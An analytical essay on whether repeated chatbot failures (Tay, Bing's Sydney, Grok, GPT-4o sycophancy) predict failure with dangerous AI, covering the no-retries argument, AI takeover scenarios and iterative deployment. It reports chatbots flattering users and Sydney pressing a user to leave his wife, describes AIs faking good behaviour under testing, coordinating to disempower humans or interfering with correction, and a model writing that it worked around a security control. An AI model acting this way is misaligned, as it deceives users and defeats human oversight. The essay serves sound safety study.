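# What repeated low-stakes AI failures imply for learning before high-stakes ones

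## What have AI companies got wrong more than once, and what is inferred from it?

AI companies have several times released chatbots that failed in public in ways the field already knew about. The chatbots praised Hitler, declared love to a journalist, or eagerly agreed with whatever a user proposed. The harm was mostly small, and the companies usually ended each episode within days by switching the product off or going back to an older version. Some writers treat these episodes as evidence about much larger dangers. They reason that companies that can't retain the lessons of embarrassing chatbots won't retain those of dangerous AI either. Others answer that companies tolerate embarrassment because it does them little harm, and would behave differently if many lives were at stake.

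### How companies set a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot today runs on a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies then give the model further training, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. As *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect correctness, safety, or whether users liked the answer.

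The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions from the company for how the model responds to users. Editing it takes little time or money and doesn't change the trained model. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on large global problems, calls such an edit the "shallowest possible fix" in the transcript of its video *MechaHitler*.

### Harm and reversibility

"Stakes" can mean how much harm a failure does or whether anyone can recover from it and try again, and people often confuse the two. An embarrassing reply that a company deletes the same day is a low-stakes failure because it does little harm and the company can try again. A high-stakes failure could cause mass harm, whether or not anyone could recover. If it also leaves nobody able to try again, as would be the case if an AI wiped out humanity, it is an irreversible failure.

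A disaster can do grave harm and still leave people a chance to do better next time. In January 1967, a cabin fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone, describe the fire in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the book's online supplement. NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, including a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven Apollo missions that later set out to land on the Moon did so. COVID-19 did far more harm, and humanity still had a chance to prepare better for the next pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity wasted that chance, because research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely as before.

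What small failures can show depends on which of the two worries a writer has in mind. A company that takes more care as the potential harm grows has at least part of an answer to worries about harm. It has less of an answer to the no-retries argument, which holds that the first AI able to defeat humanity must be safe on the first attempt, because failure leaves nobody to try again. The 80,000 Hours post *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* (October 2025) moves from one worry to the other within a few lines, warning of "much worse things" to come and of failures that nobody can quickly patch. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.)

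### The record

A failure is a repeat when the same company commits it again, or when another company commits it after the first case became public. The cases that writers cite most often run from 2016 to 2025:

- March 2016: Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. Within a day users had it posting racist and antisemitic messages.
- February 2023: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations.
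- February 2025: An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to make it ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line once users spotted it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.
- April 2025: OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.
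- May 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised stricter review, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).
- July 2025: Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty update behind this was live for 16 hours, by xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

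Tay is a commonly cited early example. Microsoft designed the chatbot to talk like a teenage girl and to learn from the people who talked to it, and some of them set out to teach it hatred. The company took it down, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and promised to bring it back only once it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and it misbehaved again, the first repeat of the failure. This repeat is stronger evidence about Microsoft's control over its releases than about whether the company had understood the original failure, since nobody there had decided that Tay was ready.

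The Sydney episode came seven years later, when Microsoft opened the new Bing to a wider audience on February 7, 2023. Willison (2023) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that the chatbot "started behaving extremely strangely". Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist with early access, had the best-known encounter. By his account in the 80,000 Hours video, the conversation began normally, but midway through the chatbot told him its secret was that it was Sydney and that it loved him. It then tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

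Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's prompts. The company thought most people would never see this. It also wrote that "this can't be done solely in the lab", meaning that it needed the public to find the faults. Releasing AI step by step, to learn from use while mistakes do limited harm, is called iterative deployment. Sydney is awkward evidence about this approach because users had again drawn a Microsoft chatbot into a persona the company did not intend, but this time the company had expected to find some of its mistakes in public.

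Whether two failures are alike enough to count as a repeat is a matter of judgement, and xAI and its critics disagreed. After the July 2025 failure, xAI spoke of an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, a group of US senators and representatives (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) wrote to Musk of "a pattern" and asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place. The triggers differed. xAI blamed the February and May failures on unapproved edits, and the July failure on an update that brought discarded instructions back into use. But each time, an instruction that xAI later disowned reached the public chatbot and nobody at the company stopped it beforehand, which is enough to call the three cases repeats by one firm.

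The connection between Tay and Grok is looser. Users baited both into praising Hitler, and both seem to have taken in live material from the internet. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, called such problems chronic in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. But Tay predates large language models, and xAI traced Grok's behaviour to stray instructions, which played no known part in Tay's. The same kind of behaviour recurred under the same kind of pressure from users. Anyone at xAI who had studied Tay would have known to test for it, but not where to find the stray instructions.

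Warnings about sycophancy came more from research than from any one scandal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points to a 2022 study in which Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk before the April release. Of these cases, sycophancy fits the "low-stakes" label least well. OpenAI could withdraw the update in a day or so, but that could not reverse the most serious harm such behaviour may cause. The company acknowledged that it raises concerns about users' mental health, and Yudkowsky and Soares link chatbot flattery to cases of psychosis and suicide.

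The list includes only failures that became scandals. It leaves out releases in which a company remembered an old failure, tested for it and prevented it, because such releases make no news. The list therefore shows that known failures recur, but not how often.

### The inference

Laid out in steps, the argument from these cases to dangerous AI goes like this:

1. Known failures recur. Companies have released systems that failed in ways they or others had already met.
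2. So the companies do not absorb the lessons. They had the information, and it did not change enough of what they did.
3. The same organisations, with the same habits, will build and run the dangerous systems.
4. So the companies will lose the lessons of dangerous failures too.

Only step 1 is an observation. Step 2 is one possible explanation of it, and step 3 is a forecast about organisations. Step 4 extends a habit from one kind of failure to another, which assumes that whatever made companies forget Tay would also make them forget something frightening.

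Yudkowsky and Soares hold AI companies to the most demanding standard, that of NASA after Apollo 1 and of American aviation, where investigators study each crash in such detail that fatal accidents stay below one per twenty million flight hours. They say AI companies do nothing comparable, and instead retrain a misbehaving model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without ever finding out what went wrong inside it. They point out that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after it had made headlines. They conclude that the companies are "not close enough to learn from their mistakes."

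OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode is evidence against the broadest reading of this claim. The company looked for a cause and named a plausible one: a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it describes how the model was trained without explaining what changed inside it. The claim still holds in a narrower form, which is that a company can identify which part of training caused a failure without knowing much about how it changed the model.

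80,000 Hours argues more from carelessness and haste. The video's host says that after Tay and Sydney, what happened to Grok was "utterly predictable", and he found that the account that introduced the name MechaHitler had been posting for years about wanting to bring Tay back. Users did try what users had tried before, so "predictable" is a fair description of the pile-on, though it fits the accident that exposed Grok to them less well. The host expects worse because far more capable systems may arrive soon, nobody can reliably control the present ones, and competing companies have too little incentive to slow down. The October post says that the industry's earlier failures hold lessons "we're not learning".

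These two versions reach the same conclusion but differ over step 2. 80,000 Hours attributes the trouble at xAI largely to a lack of care, which better incentives or stricter management could change. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the companies lack the understanding they need to learn, and care alone would not supply it. Evidence that firms become cautious when the danger is grave would therefore weaken the 80,000 Hours version a good deal and the other version much less.

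A related argument is that the public forgets AI failures. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning shot, a limited AI failure that might persuade people of a larger danger, will shock the world into acting in time. They count Bing's talk of engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes among the warnings the world has already had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement* that people insist nobody would be stupid enough to do a certain thing, then shrug when somebody does it and pick a new line that surely nobody would cross. On this argument, engineers could learn from a failure and still not act on the lesson, because nobody outside the company makes them.

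Replies to the inference aim at different steps:

- The rational-tolerance view attacks step 2: firms accept cheap failures because preventing them is not worth the cost, so a repeat may reflect a choice and not a forgotten lesson.
- Defenders of iterative deployment attack step 2 as well, on the ground that companies do learn, by repairing each failure once it has shown itself in use.
- Those who expect precaution to rise with the danger attack step 3: the organisations may be the same, but they would spend more money and time on safety when a mistake could kill.
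- Sceptics about transfer, the use of lessons from one kind of failure to prevent another, attack step 4: keeping a chatbot polite and keeping a dangerous system under control may be such different tasks that failure at one predicts little about the other.

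## Can failures one survives teach enough for a failure one does not?

Whether lessons from small failures apply to fatal ones matters most to the no-retries argument. If the first fatal failure is also the last, people can prepare for it only by studying failures they survived.

### The no-retries argument

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in 2022, as the third point of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, because he thought that people in AI safety kept mishearing it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.) The argument concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, and it runs like this:

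1. At some point people will run an AI that is able to kill everyone. The first time they do so is the first critical try.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will kill everyone, and nobody will remain to correct the mistake.
3. People must therefore learn how to align it from weaker AIs, whose failures they can survive.
4. The dangerous AI will differ from the weaker ones in ways that matter, so a method that worked on them may fail on it.

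Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that, with unlimited retries, humanity would learn within a hundred years which ideas for solving the problem work. He accepted that people can gather plenty of information from weaker systems first. But he expected them to have little time to do so, because about five other developers would reach the same dangerous level within two years of the leader.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Experimenters can safely test only an AI that is too weak to do fatal harm, and an AI that reasons well will conclude that it is too weak. Its good behaviour then is poor evidence of what it would do once it could win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

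Some faults may not exist in weaker systems. An AI cannot fake good behaviour for its testers until it can understand that they are testing it. Yudkowsky's rough guess was that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after that one. He granted that it would help to bring such faults out early in a laboratory, provided that researchers foresee them, produce them in a weak system, and find remedies that still work in a strong one.

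### Two space probes and a line of forts

The 2026 post explains the difficulty through three failures outside AI. NASA's engineers could not physically repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they had built it to accept software updates by radio. The lander worked for six years. On November 11, 1982, they sent an update meant to spare its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a correction.

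Yudkowsky concludes that a repair channel reduces the problem of distance but does not remove it. AI companies also have a repair channel, since they can withdraw or retrain a model, but it would stop working if an AI became able to interfere with it.

The loss of Mars Observer illustrates the problem of novelty. The probe cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992, and went silent 330 days later, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked, fuel and oxidiser vapours collected in the feed lines over eleven months, and the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, chambers that simulated space, and an exact understanding of the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky stresses that NASA did learn from earlier missions, and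 that this one would have failed sooner if it had learned less. That learning still wasn't enough for this probe, and he thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

The Maginot Line, a chain of forts along France's borders, is an example of ruinous failure. France began building it in 1929, applied the lessons of the First World War, and even included underground railways for supplies. French generals expected the forested Ardennes to delay a German attack for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell. The generals then knew where the gap was, but it was too late to close it. Several readers objected that French planners had built the Line to push an attack north into Belgium, which it did. That corrects the history, but France's plan as a whole still failed.

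Developers could recover from thousands of mistakes with AI and still have only one chance to survive superintelligence. Similarly, someone who starts a shoe company can make as many trial shoes as they like, but if the money runs out, the company is finished. A natural objection is that wars and AI projects allow more than one attempt, since France could lose a skirmish without losing the country, and a company can release a bad chatbot without killing anyone. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts.

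He also thinks that the danger may arrive gradually, but that this would not help. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but the French could not rebuild the Maginot Line between the first battalion and the second. One commenter, borrowing from control engineering, said the outcome depends on whether people can correct a system faster than it goes off course.

These cases show that failure can be final. They are weaker evidence that failure is likely, partly because Yudkowsky chose them for having failed. Another reader pointed out that both sides in a war get one try, and Germany's worked. To show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky also needs the other two obstacles, especially the claim that nobody understands these systems well enough. Two of the cases also involve avoidable carelessness. Readers asked why tests on a replica had not caught the Viking error, and Yudkowsky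 mentions that the French command had ignored war games in which Germany came through the Ardennes. Only Mars Observer is a fairly clear example of careful people failing because they could not learn enough beforehand.

### When is a try critical?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the idea a more exact definition in 2024. He ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Before that point, people are safe because the AI could not defeat them. Afterwards they are relying on its not wanting to, and they may not notice when the change happens. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage:

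- One AI could take over without help from any other. He thinks people may be able to prevent this, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- Several AIs could take over if they coordinated. This is harder to prevent, because the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs.
- AIs acting separately could disempower people if enough of them sought power within a short time. Stopping them from communicating would not be sufficient, since a war, or one AI's visible attempt, might prompt the rest.
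- AIs acting separately could do the same over a long time. People would then have longer to notice each attempt and undo it.

On this definition, whether step 1 of the argument holds depends partly on what people choose to do, because there is no critical try if no AI or group of AIs ever gains the advantage. Carlsmith wants people to aim to prevent any single AI from gaining it, but he doubts they can do the same for groups of AIs if AI development continues unabated.

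Carlsmith also denies that the lack of a second chance is alarming by itself. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water has only one chance to avoid swallowing a deadly poison, but nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. People can learn from failures short of extinction, such as catching an AI trying to take over. They also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The Moon landing worked because engineers had practised under safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that this kind of practice will not be possible, and he insists that this is a separate claim that needs its own defence. The reason he singles out is that AIs may actively work against attempts to find out what they want.

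### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a sharper complaint in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try and the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

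His first reason is that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on. They can also measure their progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, against standards they cannot yet meet. He also sees no need for a drastic leap from weak to strong AI, because developers can keep training a model as its intelligence gradually rises. He thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous and, if they solve it, go on to study whatever faults it would have hidden. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that Yudkowsky's framing downplays trial and error on non-critical tries.

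Yudkowsky has a good defence if the charge is about his words. The 2022 list explicitly allows for learning from weaker systems, and in 2026 he denied ever saying that people should get everything right from theory alone. Readers who took his side under the 2026 post argued that his question had always been whether people would learn enough. One compared it to asking whether the month's sales of paintings will cover the rent, which isn't answered by explaining that selling paintings brings in money. Another reader observed that NASA depends on its experiments even more because it has only one launch.

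That settles what Yudkowsky meant, but not whether he is right. "Enough" is a matter of degree, and he has not measured it. He argues that the jump from AIs that cannot kill everyone to AIs that can is much larger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and calls the opposite view incredibly stupid. The comparison is a reason to expect a large gap, but it doesn't show which lessons would still apply after the jump, and his critics disagree with him about that.

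Marks restated his own position in the comments under the same post. At each level of AI capability, he wrote, there is some probability of a catastrophe from which nobody can recover, so there will indeed be critical tries. If p₁ is the risk at the first of them, p₂ the risk at the next one given that the first went well, and so on, then the chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

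Ten tries with a 2% risk each would leave an 82% chance of survival. The risk per try would have to fall quickly for there to be any chance of surviving an endless series. One commenter noted that this chance would be zero if the risk on the nth try shrank only in proportion to 1/n. Marks expects the series to end, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can deal with whatever comes next.

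He believes that work on weaker AIs can lower these risks substantially. Researchers could learn about alignment and use the weaker AIs as research assistants, and society could gain time to strengthen its defences. He says the benefit depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they do the work, and how similar those systems are to the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's post did not change his estimate, because it did not address what he considers the best reasons to expect such work to help.

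Christiano is less optimistic about whether institutions will solve alignment in time. Engineers usually solve problems because failures force them to, and he thinks this may not happen with alignment. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving it, so nothing would force them to solve it until too late. He concludes that having no second try makes the problem "vastly harder" for institutions but has much less effect on its scientific difficulty. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, but COVID-19 made him less confident.

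### Learning by releasing

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for deploying a succession of less powerful AI systems first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI argued that this would provide experience of running the systems in the real world and let people and governments adjust "while the stakes are relatively low". The company expected to grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits.

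In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a sudden leap that developers could prepare for only by treating each weaker system with great caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of gradually improving systems, and reasoned that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

OpenAI had presented its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as a product of the older thinking. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputed this, saying that releasing GPT-2 in stages had already been an example of iterative deployment, as The Decoder reported. According to Fortune (2025), he also complained that the new statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The wording of the GPT-2 passage seems to have changed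 as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI called such caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The current text calls it "outsized" and acknowledges that safety lessons can come from it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more casual about the mistakes involved in learning at the TED conference in April 2025. In the excerpt printed in *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*, he said he believed society works out how to get technology right over time, "with some big mistakes along the way". That has been true of most technologies, but it depends on society surviving each big mistake. According to the no-retries argument, that condition fails for superintelligence.

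Gradual progress does help with step 4. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, what people learned from the last one should mostly apply to the next. But a series of small steps still includes a first system that could defeat humanity, and the change that worries Yudkowsky, from an AI that could not win to one that could, might happen within a single step. OpenAI partly acknowledges this. It describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and in 2023 it thought that an AI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. The doctrine is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people cannot learn from weaker systems, but it expresses only a hope, with no estimate, that they will learn enough.

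OpenAI's other reason for iterative deployment, that it gives society time to adapt, may answer the no-retries argument better. If gradual release helped the world build defences that no AI could overcome, Carlsmith's critical try would never arrive. OpenAI would then need the defences to keep pace with the AIs, but it would not need lessons that carry over perfectly.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example of the method. Staff using a new model that could pursue a task on its own for very long periods found it taking unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. The company reasonably takes this as support for iterative deployment, since limited use exposed the faults before a wider release.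 The episode also fits Yudkowsky's point about novelty. Tests designed for earlier models did not show how a more persistent one would behave, and OpenAI could learn from the surprise because it was survivable.

### What made Apollo 1 instructive

How much engineers can learn from a failure they survive depends a good deal on whether they can find its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with Apollo 1 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NASA's engineers understood every component of the craft. They could identify the worn wire and the leaky coolant line, and they could explain that the crew had not got out because the hatch would not open until the cabin lost pressure, and the controls for venting it were behind the fire. Each finding suggested something to change in the next spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares call Apollo 1 "almost a working rocket", close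 enough to success that NASA could learn from the disaster what was wrong.

They compare AI developers to alchemists, who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was the poison. A frightened alchemist might still not know which substance to avoid. They think AI companies likewise cannot find out what goes wrong inside a misbehaving model, because developers grow these systems through training rather than design them part by part.

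Developers have sometimes traced a failure to a cause outside the model, as with Grok's stray instructions and GPT-4o's reward signal. OpenAI went further in its 2026 account, reporting the result of acting on a diagnosis. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the new model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer.

Changing the suspected cause and watching the effect is a reasonable test of a diagnosis, and a stronger one than retraining a model until the trouble becomes rare. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. OpenAI introduced closer monitoring at about the same time, so the lack of serious incidents since the model's return is only weak evidence that the memory training worked. The diagnosis also leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. In one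 case the model wrote that it was working around a security control, which forgetfulness does not seem to explain.

The finding would also be of limited use on a critical try. Developers might expect models to forget instructions less often as they improve, but Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that remembers its instructions and has its own reasons to ignore them. NASA could apply its lesson to a cabin that nobody had built yet because it knew why a spark is more dangerous in pure oxygen. OpenAI knows that a certain kind of training helped one model, but it has no account of what the training changed. It can therefore use the remedy with most confidence on models that resemble this one, and the dangerous AI may not be one of them.

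Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case if they mean that AI companies lack explanations that would hold for a very different system. They think this could change, and can imagine an international coalition with tight monitoring learning from an AI's near escape. They also think careful people make mistakes, and describe errors like those behind Apollo 1 as common among rocket engineers even when lives are at stake.

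### Knowledge and diligence

People could fail the first critical try because they lack knowledge, meaning that everything they could learn from survivable failures still falls short of what they need. They could also fail through a lack of diligence, if they could have learned enough but did not make the effort to learn it or to use it.

The no-retries argument is about knowledge, so it would apply to a company as careful as NASA, which lost Mars Observer despite years of preparation. Even if no AI company had ever repeated an embarrassing mistake, the first AI able to defeat humanity would still be new, and there would be no second try after a fatal failure. To answer the argument, somebody would have to show that lessons from weaker systems carry over well enough, or that people can prevent any AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

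The record of public failures is mainly evidence about how diligent companies are, which is a separate premise. xAI let unapproved instructions reach the public twice in four months. Checking changes before they go live is ordinary practice in software and requires no new understanding of machine intelligence. A company that neglects such checks might also neglect a reliable method of alignment if researchers found one.

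Diligence also affects how much people learn. Marks thinks the value of early work depends on the time available, the quality of the work, and how similar weak AIs are to dangerous ones. The first two depend largely on how companies behave, while the third is mostly outside their control. Christiano's worry about institutions also concerns company behavior, since he expects companies to be able to push ahead without solving the problem.

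Repeated blunders weaken the case for iterative deployment more than they support Yudkowsky's argument, which does not depend on companies being careless. Iterative deployment requires careful companies, because a firm learns nothing from a failure in public use unless it studies the failure and changes what it does next. A repeated failure is evidence about what a company knows how to prevent only if the company tried hard to prevent it and could not.

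## Does a repeated cheap failure show that a company cannot do better, or that it does not try?

In the spring of 2023, people in AI safety argued over this question using the example of SpaceX's Starship rocket. On April 20, SpaceX flew both stages of Starship together for the first time. It planned for the booster to drop away after a few minutes while the spacecraft went on around the world, but the two never separated, and the rocket tumbled and exploded four minutes into the flight. Fortune (2023) reported that it carried no people or satellites. SpaceX's staff cheered anyway, and OPB (2023) quoted the company's view that in such a test "success comes from what we learn."

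### The dispute over Starship

Yudkowsky responded on Twitter that if the first prototype of your most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit perfectly and land safely, you may be great at running a rocket company but you aren't qualified to run an AGI company. He added that no other human is qualified either, and that people should shut the work down.

Many readers took this as a complaint about SpaceX. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) collected their replies and tried to explain what Yudkowsky had meant. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, objected that Musk's plans had never depended on getting the rocket right the first time. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the risk trade-off in the two cases "totally different". On this rational-tolerance view, SpaceX could afford to lose a rocket, so it didn't spend the money needed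 to prevent the loss.

SpaceX's plans support Graham's point. The company wasn't trying to land either stage, so even a flawless flight would have fallen short of Yudkowsky's standard. Musk had said beforehand that he hoped for "about a 50% chance of reaching orbit", according to Fortune. The weekend before the launch, he set an even lower standard, saying he would probably count it a success if the rocket got far enough from the pad before something went wrong (Wattles, 2023, *What's riding on the SpaceX Starship launch*).

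Yudkowsky answered Ladish that Musk would still have preferred a perfect flight and hadn't set out to fail where Starship failed. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how much SpaceX would have spent to get a perfect flight. Yudkowsky conceded to Graham that he had written the tweet badly, and agreed that Musk couldn't have made the first launch go perfectly and shouldn't have tried. His claim was that humans in general couldn't hurriedly build a superintelligence and have it work the first time, because a species that could would find rockets so easy that its first Starship wouldn't explode either.

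Mowshowitz accepted the point about AI but noted that the Starship example is ambiguous. It might show that people can't get such things right the first time, or only that they choose not to or didn't realise they needed to.

One commenter under his post addressed that gap by arguing that capable people take on harder tasks until they fail now and then, rather than stay with ones they can do perfectly, because the expected return is highest there. He concluded that their failure rate mostly reflects how much failure they can accept. Another commenter asked whether a trapeze artist working without a net should look for a harder act if he isn't falling half the time. The first replied that this was his point, since the artist practises until the risk is small enough to accept, while SpaceX could accept a large one.

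SpaceX's later flights fit this picture fairly well. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the returning booster. The company then lost spacecraft of a newer version on the eighth and ninth flights, and in May 2026 it lost the booster on the twelfth, the first flight of an even newer version. SpaceX was clearly learning, and its losses continued because it kept introducing new versions.

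A third commenter made a better argument for Yudkowsky's side. Failure teaches a lot but isn't free, and anyone competent enough to avoid it with slightly more effort would do so. SpaceX's high failure rate therefore suggests that it was already working near the limit of what people can do, on a problem far easier than AGI.

### What would it have cost not to fail?

Christiano granted the analogy in his reply to Mowshowitz. He supposed that deploying a powerful AI without a takeover is exactly as hard as building a rocket with twice the thrust of any tested before and having it fly correctly the first time, and that any organisation able to do one can do the other. The important question is then how much more it costs to succeed without failing first. Christiano thought an extra 10% would be real but manageable, double the cost would be a problem but nowhere near doom, and ten times the cost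 would leave people with a hard political problem to solve.

He thought the explosion showed only that developing Starship without ever failing would have cost at least 1% more, or maybe 10%. He guessed that the real figure was well above 10%, but he based that guess almost entirely on other evidence. He saw no sign that the failure had surprised SpaceX or that the company had tried hard to avoid it.

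Christiano therefore accepted a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, that the fastest and easiest way for Musk to build AI would lead to an AI takeover. Musk might still be fit to run an AGI company if he gave up a technical lead, or if he worked under rules that forbid the easiest way and perhaps helped to create them. One reader called this obviously impossible in an arms race and doubted that such laws would come in time. Christiano pointed out that many industries already face laws against doing things the fastest way. The reader may well be right, but the objection is about whether companies will make sacrifices for safety, while Yudkowsky's tweet was about whether they could succeed if they did.

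Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky's argument depended on another premise. If Yudkowsky thinks that getting it right the first time adds 10% to the cost of a rocket but 1,000% to the cost of an AGI, then his real claim is that alignment is so much harder than other engineering that a society able to solve it would never need trial and error for an ordinary problem like building a rocket. Christiano found this conceivable but would bet against it.

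A commenter thought Christiano was badly underestimating the cost of avoiding a failed first launch, and guessed that the chance of failure falls only logarithmically with budget and time. Even under a more optimistic assumption, the commenter argued, cutting that chance from 10% to 1% takes ten times the budget, and eliminating it takes an infinite budget. Christiano compared the logarithmic version to saying that 90% reliability takes ten people, 99% takes a hundred, and 99.99% takes a hundred million. He didn't find that reasonable, though he asked for examples of problems that had worked out that way. He preferred the more optimistic assumption, and added that the first Starship had probably faced a chance of failure far above 90%. The cost of reducing such a high chance of failure is different from the cost of eliminating the last fraction of a percent.

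The commenter then shifted from money to feedback. He said he routinely wrote almost faultless code when he knew what he was doing, but almost never on the first try, and that with a new design nobody has had the chance to learn what they are doing. He thought humanity's chances were negligible if it needed a perfect first try, although he expected plenty of chances to iterate as AI improves. Christiano agreed that engineers need feedback, and that even a 50% chance of a successful first launch would take experiments. But he thought the argument depended entirely on conflating having no retries with having no chance to experiment, a conflation he had complained about in 2022.

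### A simple model of precaution

A small model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of these writers proposed it. A firm is about to launch something and can spend an amount x on precaution, with delay counted as money. The chance of failure, p(x), falls as x rises, and a failure costs the firm L. The firm picks x to minimise its total expected cost:

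x + p(x)L

A firm stops spending on precaution when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. That calculation counts only the firm's own loss, which is limited, and not the loss to the rest of the world.

How the firm responds to higher stakes depends on the shape of p(x). Suppose first that every extra million dollars cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. Then p = e^(−kx), where k measures how effective precaution is. Total cost is lowest where kLe^(−kx) = 1, so the firm accepts a failure rate of 1/(kL) and spends ln(kL)/k to reach it. (If kL is less than 1, it spends nothing.)

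Suppose k is 1 per $1 million. A firm that would lose $2 million from a failure spends $0.69 million on precaution and fails half the time. If the same firm, with the same skills, would lose $2 billion, it spends $7.6 million and fails 0.05% of the time. With a thousand times as much at stake, it spends about eleven times as much and fails a thousandth as often. Someone who had watched only its low-stakes launches would have seen it fail half the time.

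Engineers sometimes describe costs this way. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about the "march of nines" from 90% reliability to 99%, 99.9% and beyond. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, as quoted by the software company Superagent (2025). With k at 1 per $1 million, each nine would cost $2.3 million. But developers of self-driving cars can test the real product on real roads as they add nines, while AI developers can't test under the real conditions of a first critical try before it happens.

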